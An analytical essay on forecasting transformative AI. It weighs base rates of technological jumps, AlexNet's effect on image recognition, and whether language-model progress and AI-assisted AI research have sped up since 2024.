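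One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one that reveals the chance of success in every later trial. Davidson agreed that a constant chance was unrealistic but argued that it didn't affect the result much. When he tried a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, it gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades its yearly chances were within a factor of two of those from the constant-chance model. This is a good defense if we don't know how many steps remain, but a weaker one if we can see which steps researchers have finished.

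As of December 2026, Davidson's estimate is out of date because its inputs changed faster than he expected. When he wrote, the largest training run he knew of was OpenAI's GPT-3, at about $4.6 million. He assumed that the most expensive run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing power in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

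The larger problem is that the framework leaves out everything AI has learned to do. Any year without AGI lowers the estimated hazard, even if AI improves enormously that year. When Davidson assumed no AGI by 2025, his estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. People who followed AI's progress raised their estimates instead. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Davidson had warned that his method was only a starting point and excluded what some people would consider the most important evidence.

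Later models include that evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median of 2050. Davidson's later model and Epoch AI's GATE model kept that method but added the effect of AI automating AI research. These models depend on many more assumptions than the semi-informative prior. The prior is still useful for a breakthrough from an unknown direction, where there may be no progress to measure and the planner knows little more than how long people have been looking.

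### When the sizes of advances have a fat tail

The *sizes* of advances can also have a fat-tailed distribution, which affects what the planner can learn from a record of small ones. *AGI as a Black Swan Event* contrasts technological breakthroughs with human height. Nobody is ten times taller than average, so anyone can guess that a stranger is between one and two meters tall. The impact of research varies far more, and one discovery can matter more than thousands of others. Insurers face the same problem with large claims. *Aggregation of Dependent Risks in Mixtures of Exponential Distributions and Extensions* (2017) notes that insurers commonly use the Pareto distribution to describe such claims.

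Among 100 people, the tallest accounts for only a little over 1% of their combined height. Suppose there are 100 advances in AI, and the largest puts AI 100 months ahead of its trend, the next 50 months, the next 33, and so on down to one month. The largest accounts for 19% of the total and the top ten for 56%. If the sizes instead fell with the square of the rank, so that the second was a quarter of the largest and the third a ninth, the largest would account for 61%, and an average advance size measured before it happened would be far too low.

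The tail also determines how likely a future advance is to be much larger than any past one. Suppose one advance in 100 is worth at least 100 months. With the fat tail in the first example, one in 1,000 is worth at least 1,000 months, so there is about a 10% chance that the next 100 advances will include one that large. With an exponential tail, the chance for each advance would be 1 in 10^20, and the planner could ignore it.

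A short record without a large step isn't enough to determine which tail is right. If such a step comes once every 50 years on average, a ten-year record has an 82% chance of not containing one. Someone who began with even odds between "once every 50 years" and "never" should lower the probability of the first only to 45% after ten years without a large step. It would take about 35 such years to cut the odds in half. AI's short history is one reason to study jumps in other technologies as well.

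This argument is easy to overuse, because it can make any absence of jumps look unimportant. Evidence that the *impact* of research has a fat tail doesn't prove that jumps in AI capabilities have one. AlexNet changed the field without putting image recognition ten years ahead of its trend. A discovery can be very influential because thousands of people spend the next decade building on it, which would look like gradual progress to the planner.

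If jumps in ability have a fat tail, the breakthrough hazard depends on how far AI still has to go. Suppose there are three notable advances a year, and the chance that one of them is worth more than *x* months of usual progress is 1 ÷ *x*. If transformative AI is 12 years away at the usual pace, an advance has to be worth 144 months to reach it at once, and the hazard is 3 ÷ 144, or about 2% a year. After six years of steady progress, the remaining distance is 72 months and the hazard is about 4%. Six years without a breakthrough would also be weak evidence that large advances are rarer than the planner had assumed. If she was unsure of the hazard and her initial estimate averaged 2%, that evidence alone would lower it only to 1.8%. As long as gradual progress continues, she shouldn't cut her 3% just because the breakthrough hasn't come.

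## How often technologies jump, and whether computer vision did

The planner can check her 3% against the history of other technologies. When AI Impacts argued in 2018 that jumps are rare, it had confirmed only about five that were equal to more than ten years of progress. Over the next two years, its researchers found dozens more. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large jumps had turned out to be more common than she used to think, "though still not that common". This weakens the arguments for gradual progress that relied on jumps being rare. How much depends on what the researchers counted as a jump and where they looked.

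### What AI Impacts counted

The researchers studied 21 cases from the history of technology, including bridges, explosives and chess programs, and collected data on 38 related trends. They measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came, usually by extending that trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. They counted anything over ten years as a jump and anything over 100 as a large one. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

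| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps that were both large and robust, since one event can cause jumps in several trends. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

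Some of these events mattered very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. By contrast, the group found no robust jump from penicillin or the printing press in the trends it examined.

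Jumps were most common in qualities that were useful but not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. That fits Christiano's argument about competition, since shipowners competed for profit rather than size. Grace left open whether more effort makes a trend smoother. But if the pattern holds, broad measures of what AI is worth to people should jump less often than scores on narrow tests.

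### The size of one jump

Nuclear weapons show how the calculation works. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the rating of the best explosives rose from around 0.5 to around 2, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of about 4,500. That is about 11 more doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts, with more detailed data, got about 7,000 years. If the old trend was linear rather than exponential, the bomb came about three million years early.

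The jump is enormous on either curve, partly because explosives had hardly been improving. The same jump would equal far fewer years of progress on a measure that doubles every four months, as METR's time horizon was doing in early 2026 by Kokotajlo's estimate. On such a measure, a fivefold advance like the *Great Eastern* would equal nine months of progress and an advance as large as the atomic bomb less than four years, so neither would pass the ten-year test.

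The choice of measure matters just as much. In 1858 the fastest ships took more than a week to cross the Atlantic, and the first telegraph cable carried a 98-word message across in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts this at 2,085 years of progress for a 140-character message, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about six weeks, and there wasn't another working one until 1866.

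A broader measure multiplies how much information a line can carry by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years on that measure between 1840 and 2015. (According to a 2023 note, the page contains errors, though probably not ones that change this result.) So the telegraph transformed communication for a merchant sending one urgent price, but may not have helped someone sending a long report.

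Some of the jumps came from a steady trend crossing a threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship, and the record reflected all the speed airplanes had gained since 1903 at once. If the Wright brothers' first airplane had been able to cross at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

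The intercontinental missile had even less room for a gradual start. Its engines burn for only a small part of the flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that someone who had compared the trends in rocket and airplane speeds could have predicted the jump, just as someone tracking the right quantity could have foreseen Fermi's reactor.

Progress also seems to speed up after a jump. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace described this pattern as a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

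### Cases chosen because they looked sudden

None of these counts is a base rate, because the researchers looked for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that they also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for good examples. This produced about 90 candidates, and the group had not finished investigating around 50 of them. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the sample is probably "heavily skewed" toward large jumps.

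Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust jump, but the share among all trends could be much lower. If people would have thought to suggest only one trend in ten, and just 2% of the trends nobody suggested contain such a jump, the share for all trends would be 5%. Nobody knows the real figures, and AI Impacts offers its own only as a loose upper bound. Some error also runs in the other direction, because the group studied many trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps in the rest.

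Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the problem by using a list that other people had made for another purpose. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, read about each, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list), including those in aviation, radar, printing and aluminum.

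Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust if someone examined them as carefully as AI Impacts would. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies on his list and found large, robust jumps in three of them, which is a little evidence for his guess.

Sempere's judgments are easy to dispute. One of the 12 is a type of transistor that later made modern chips possible, but it was slower and less reliable than its rivals at first, and the cost of computing fell at about the same rate before and after its invention. Sempere thought that AI Impacts set the bar too high, since its list of large and robust jumps leaves out the fall in book prices after the invention of printing. His entries also vary a lot in breadth. "Robotics" covers many more technologies that could jump than "condoms" does, and AI is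 at least as broad as robotics. Still, his list is fairly neutral, so the rough answer it gives is more useful here than a precise answer from a list of suspected jumps.

### From a rate per technology to a rate per year

The 24% and 8% figures cover the whole history of a technology, which can be very long, so it would be a serious mistake to take even the lower one as the chance that AI will jump in the next few years.

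Sempere estimated the yearly chance of a big jump from how long technologies that had one took to reach their first. Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750 for any technology older than that. The average wait was 88 years, which suggests a chance of about 1% a year. But that rate applies only to technologies that jump at some point. If about 10% of technologies do, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year, or 1% over a decade.

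The answer depends heavily on when counting starts. When Sempere counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, and the yearly chance was about a twelfth as high. The shorter wait is probably the better guide to AI. The first big jump on his list after printing came around 1850, so the centuries before the industrial revolution aren't very informative.

AI Impacts also arrived at about 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps, by working out a rate for each trend and averaging the rates. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total years across all trends gives only about 0.02%. For example, if one trend had a single jump in 100 years and another had one in 5,000, their rates would be 1% and 0.02%, which average 0.51%. Combined, they would have two jumps in 5,100 years, or 0.04% a year. Ancient trends with thousands of years without a jump, such as the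 height of the tallest building, lower the combined rate.

The planner's 3% is 30 times the 0.1% rate, but that rate covers only jumps of over 100 years, and a smaller jump could be enough for her scenario. If steady progress would transform the world in 2040, a jump of 14 years would transform it now. The study found 20 robust jumps of over ten years, compared with 14 of over 100, so using the lower threshold would raise the rate only to about 0.14%. Counting all 88 jumps, including those that broke from a very unclear trend, would raise it to about 0.6%. Correcting for the bias in how people chose the cases would lower both figures.

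AI also has many trends that could jump. If ten unrelated abilities each had a 0.3% chance of jumping in a given year, the chance that at least one jumped that year would be about 3%. But the planner's 3% is the chance of a breakthrough that transforms the world, which a sudden leap in translation or weather forecasting wouldn't do.

To adjust for AI, Sempere guessed that there was a 30% chance it would have a large, robust jump at some point, and that if so, the chance was about 2% a year. Multiplied, these give 0.6% a year. He said he based this on his experience as a forecaster and not on any systematic method.

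The history of technology therefore supports a chance of at most a few tenths of a percent a year. If the planner wants to keep her 3%, she has to justify most of it with reasons specific to AI, such as the chance that AI will start to speed up its own development.

### How far AlexNet jumped

Computer vision is the obvious place to look for a jump within AI. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labeled photographs, and a yearly contest based on it began in 2010. Each program got five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

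| Year | Lowest error rate | Reduction from the year before | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | Features designed by hand |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | Features designed by hand |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | Deep neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | Deep neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 47% | Deep neural networks |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet. Most of their rivals wrote programs that sorted photographs by features people had chosen in advance, such as the directions of edges. AlexNet learned its own features from 1.2 million labeled examples. Without AlexNet, the contest would have shown no progress in 2012, because the second-best team had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than that of the 2011 winner.

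AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured the jump in three ways, because it isn't obvious how to put error rates on a scale. One is the change in percentage points, but cutting the error from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The other two are the number of times the error has halved and the number of photographs a program classifies for each mistake.

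| Scale | Progress from 2010 to 2011 | Progress from 2011 to 2012 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of error | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Halvings of the error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

On the first scale, for example, AlexNet made 9.4 points of progress when the usual pace was 2.4 points a year. That is nearly four years of progress in one year, so the result came about three years early. The team also entered a version trained on extra photographs, which had an error rate of 15.3%. Using that result, the jump on the third scale is about seven years, still less than ten.

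The "usual pace" is a weak baseline because it comes from a single year of progress. If the winner in 2011 had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 14 years early on the third scale, but with a winning score of 24.6%, it would have been only three years early. Whether AlexNet counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on a difference of about one percentage point in the 2011 winner's score. The organizers also changed some of the categories in both 2011 and 2012, so the photographs weren't the same from year to year.

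Comparing results on the photographs from the 2010 contest avoids the change in categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, reports that AlexNet's error on them was 17.0%. The 2010 winner's error was 28.2%, and the best result published since then, in 2011, was 25.7%. On the same three scales, these figures give a jump of between two and a half and five years. So the changing categories probably didn't distort the measurement much, though this comparison also relies on one year of earlier progress.

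An older contest called PASCAL VOC, running since 2005, included object detection, in which a program has to find each object in a photograph and mark where it is. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) report in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that progress on this task was slow between 2010 and 2012. They trained a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet and then adapted it to detection, which raised the best score on the contest's 2010 test from 40.4% to 53.7%. That gain equals about 13 years of progress if older methods had been improving by one point a year, or a little over four years if they had been improving by three. Detection may well have had the larger jump, but it wasn't among the trends that AI Impacts measured.

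### What the error rate left out

Even if four years is about right for AlexNet itself, it understates how far computer vision got ahead of its earlier trend. Suppose a company in 2011 needed a program as accurate as a trained person, who gets about 5.1% of the photographs wrong. The error rate had fallen by about 9% in the past year, and at that pace the company would have had to wait until about 2029. If it had then updated its forecast to start from AlexNet's lower error rate, and assumed that progress would return to its old pace, the new date would have been about 2025. The program that He and colleagues built passed the human score in 2015.

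The company's first forecast was wrong by 14 years. AlexNet's jump accounts for about four of those years, and the faster progress that followed accounts for the other ten. The image-classification error rate fell by about 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, and the improvements of 2014 and 2015 were both proportionally larger than AlexNet's. Computer vision had a modest jump and a very large trend break, and a study that looks only for jumps will miss the trend break.

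AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people without special training had a median error of 19% on the task. AlexNet was the first program in the contest to do better than that. Image recognition had taken more than 14 years to reach this level, and it took only three more to pass a trained person. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the error was down to 2.25% by 2017, and the organizers retired this part of the contest.

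Researchers changed their methods after AlexNet. Before 2012, most of them believed that a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task. The leading conference in the field had rejected a paper by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun because its method gave no insight into such design. At the workshop where AlexNet's results came out, people argued about whether its success would carry over to anything else. A year later, the vast majority of entries in the contest used deep neural networks. The contest also grew, with 24 teams in 2013 compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

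Deep learning was also spreading outside computer vision, and its results in speech and games led Karnofsky to take early dates seriously. In 2019 Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for work that had made deep networks "a critical component of computing", as Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* reported. None of this would show up in a measurement of how many photographs a program mislabeled in 2012, though AlexNet doesn't deserve the credit for all of it, since the gains in speech came first.

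One could object that any event looks smooth if someone searches long enough for the right curve. Coronavirus cases followed a fairly smooth curve in early 2020, but they still surprised governments that weren't watching it. Suddenness also depends on how much time people need to respond. AlexNet was sudden for someone who had spent ten years designing image features by hand, whatever the size of the jump. But the three years from AlexNet to human-level accuracy on a test might have been enough time for a government worried about mass surveillance to act.

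### The signs before 2012

A well-informed observer could have predicted some of this. In 2011, neural networks from a Swiss laboratory won a contest in recognizing traffic signs. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported that the networks made half as many errors as people did. Schmidhuber's own history, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), says the best method without neural networks made six times as many errors as the laboratory's networks. In 2012 the same laboratory won contests in finding dividing cells in images of breast tissue and in tracing the outlines of neurons. By its count, it had then won eight international contests since 2009.

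These were narrow tasks. Traffic signs have standard shapes and colors, and a skeptic could reasonably doubt that the same method would distinguish a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs. A planner could have seen from the early wins that the method was improving, and that the remaining question was whether it would still work on a bigger problem. That would have justified giving more weight to a sudden change in computer vision, though not confidently predicting one.

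Researchers had worked on networks like AlexNet since the 1980s, before the contests began, and had largely given up on training the deepest ones. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton later wrote that the networks had simply needed far more labeled data and computation, and they called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". Graphics chips of a kind sold for video games supplied the computation, and AlexNet trained on two of them for five or six days. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that many people were skeptical in 2006 when Nvidia announced the software that made these chips usable for other work.

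AlexNet therefore looks more like the crossing of a threshold than the discovery of a missing idea. Some of its gains came from small improvements that added up. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging the guesses of five networks brought it down to 16.4%. Someone who tracked only the winning error rates in 2010 and 2011 would have learned almost nothing about what was coming, but anyone could have seen how large the available datasets were and that the price of computation was falling. It would help the planner to watch the same two things for methods that might replace today's AI, as well as the scores of the current leaders.

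She also has to decide what to do when a new method produces a surprising result. It would be wrong to treat every one as the next AlexNet, because some huge jumps aren't improved on for a long time. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, and it apparently took 40 years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. AlexNet's jump was far smaller, but other people could copy and improve on the method, and they did so almost immediately. In the 2013 contest, nine teams beat AlexNet's score from the year before.

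## Whether language models have advanced by jumps or along trends

Computer vision made a small jump in 2012 and then progressed much faster than before. Language models have followed nearly the same pattern since 2024. The date the planner estimates under steady progress depends on whether the faster pace lasts, and the 3% chance she gives a breakthrough depends partly on whether single ideas caused the faster pace.

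### Two measures of progress

A typical AI test is useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

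METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure a model's time horizon, the length of tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of its hundred or more software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours or can do half of everything people do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on a third and failed in every run on another third.

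Measurements at the long end of this scale are shaky. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, METR released an update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update and notes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

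### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted the results of later models. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score on mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

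The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't been training models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress on other work may have been slower.

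Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the index for reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, and another for earlier models, which rises 6. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the new line was 4.7 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. By December 2026 the gap was 22 points, or almost three and a half years. The initial jump accounts for nine months of that lead, and the faster pace accounts for the other two years and eight months.

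Someone who extended the old trend line in September 2024 would have expected a score of 166 around the end of 2029. GPT-6 Astra reached it in September 2026, about three years earlier. This error is much smaller than the 14 years in computer vision, but it also came mostly from the change of pace.

The two lines make the break look sharper than it was. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and the acceleration of METR's time horizon to October. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well as the two lines. Companies were making several changes at around the same time, including using more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. We can't determine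 from the data how much each change contributed.

GPT-4 may have been a larger jump than anything since. It scored 126 in March 2023, while versions of its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, released later that year scored 113 and 118. At six points a year, that is a lead of one to two years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months. But Epoch's old trend line begins with GPT-4, so comparing the two lines can't show whether GPT-4 itself was a jump.

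The faster pace might be temporary. If reinforcement learning used 1% of a company's training budget in 2024, the company could increase that share tenfold at little cost, but a second tenfold increase would take the whole budget. After that, reinforcement learning could grow no faster than total spending. If companies did start from a share that low, the slowdown should have begun to show by now, but it hasn't. GPT-6 Astra was on the trend line in September, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks models could complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November. METR's long-run doubling time had been 196 days, or about six and a half months.

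Even if progress slowed to six points a year now, it would stay almost three and a half years ahead of the old trend. A planner who expects a slowdown should flatten her curve from now on, but she shouldn't return to the dates she forecast in 2024.

### Where the models of 2026 fall

The table compares several leading models with Epoch's trend for reasoning models. The last column converts each model's difference from the trend into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

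| Model | Released | Score | Trend at the time | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 6 weeks ahead |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | 8 weeks behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | 159.5 | 5 weeks ahead |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 6 weeks ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 2 weeks ahead |
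| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.6 | 2 weeks ahead |

None of the 13 reasoning models that set a record before September was more than about six weeks ahead of the trend line, partly because Epoch fitted the line to those same models. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because it came out after Epoch had collected its data, and its score fell almost exactly on the line. Epoch revises its scores as it adds tests, so one-point differences are not meaningful. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, moved from 161 to 162 between the September data and the comparison in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

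Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index. They should therefore score at least 166, GPT-6 Astra's score, which would put them no more than about ten weeks behind the early December trend of 168.8. Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting model was 165 to 175, and even 175 is only five months ahead of the trend. A model would have to score 183 to be a full year ahead. That is 17 points above GPT-6 Astra, a gain that normally takes 14 months.

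Claude Mythos Preview is the most disputed case. Its score of 161 is an outside estimate converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, and is probably a little too high. But Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that on Anthropic's version, the model made about six months of progress in two. According to the notes on Anthropic's analysis in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the recent trend is 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which model marks the start of "recent".

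One reason for the disagreement is that Anthropic was catching up. In November 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was nearly four months behind the trend for all companies. Between that release and Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose by about 23 points a year, while the record for the whole field rose by about 17. Todd also thought Mythos might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run, since it cost about five times as much to use. A run like that brings forward progress that would have come later anyway, and the company can't repeat it every few months.

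Both measures that show this smooth progress are running out of difficult tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Once a model gets a perfect score, even a much more capable model can only match it. The record is therefore good evidence against large jumps up to the middle of 2026, but weaker evidence about the newest models.

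### How steady progress produces sudden results

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks, and the institute did not deliberately leave a way into this one. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never took it over. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, without human help. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

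On Epoch's index, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only four points apart, which is three or four months of ordinary progress. A small gain in general ability can turn failure into success on a test near the limit of what models can do. Suppose a model with a score of 164 has even odds of taking over the network, and each further point multiplies the odds by seven. A model at 162 would then succeed about 2% of the time, and one at 166 about 98% of the time. Ten runs of the weaker model would probably all fail, so anyone watching only the success rate would have no reason to expect the stronger model to succeed.

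The result has caveats. The institute turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company might have noticed the attack. But a company that judged its safety by the July failures would have had only about two months to rebuild its defenses before a much more dangerous model appeared.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If a model gets credit only when every digit of a long answer is right, it will seem to improve suddenly, but counting correct digits makes the same improvement look gradual.

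"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" is right that a better measure can reveal progress earlier, but "mirage" is the wrong word for many real tasks, where completing most of the steps still doesn't achieve the goal. The owner of a network, for example, mostly cares whether an attacker gets all the way in. Planners should track partial success, such as how many steps of an attack models can complete, but the consequences may still come suddenly.

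Scores can also change without any change in the model. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test, with the test's standard supporting software and 99.9% with a different setup. Many people would expect a smaller gap between one generation of models and the next. On the index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, Astra only matched Claude Fable 5.1, though at about 40% of the cost per task.

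Models have been less impressive at ordinary work than on tests. Hong gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for the feedback loop because an AI that takes over research has to decide what is worth testing.

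Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the time horizon with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as quickly as test performance, it would be only a year and a half behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the planner's steady-progress date should be later than the test scores alone suggest.

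### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The acceleration of 2024 probably had little to do with AI improving itself, since the models then weren't good enough to do much research. The evidence that AI is helping to improve AI comes mainly from the past year.

METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, based on 11 weeks of work with the company between August and October 2026. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

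The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. Catching up may also be part of the explanation, because a company that is behind can improve faster than the field by adopting methods that others have proved, until it takes the lead.

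*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. METR is much less certain of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, that is slight evidence that some of the gains came from methods others could copy.

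Researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. After Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Todd was skeptical, since an earlier METR study had found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6. Research also needs chips and time for experiments, so Todd calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's figures for October imply about 1.7. The two estimates come from different methods, but AI's contribution seems to have grown over the summer.

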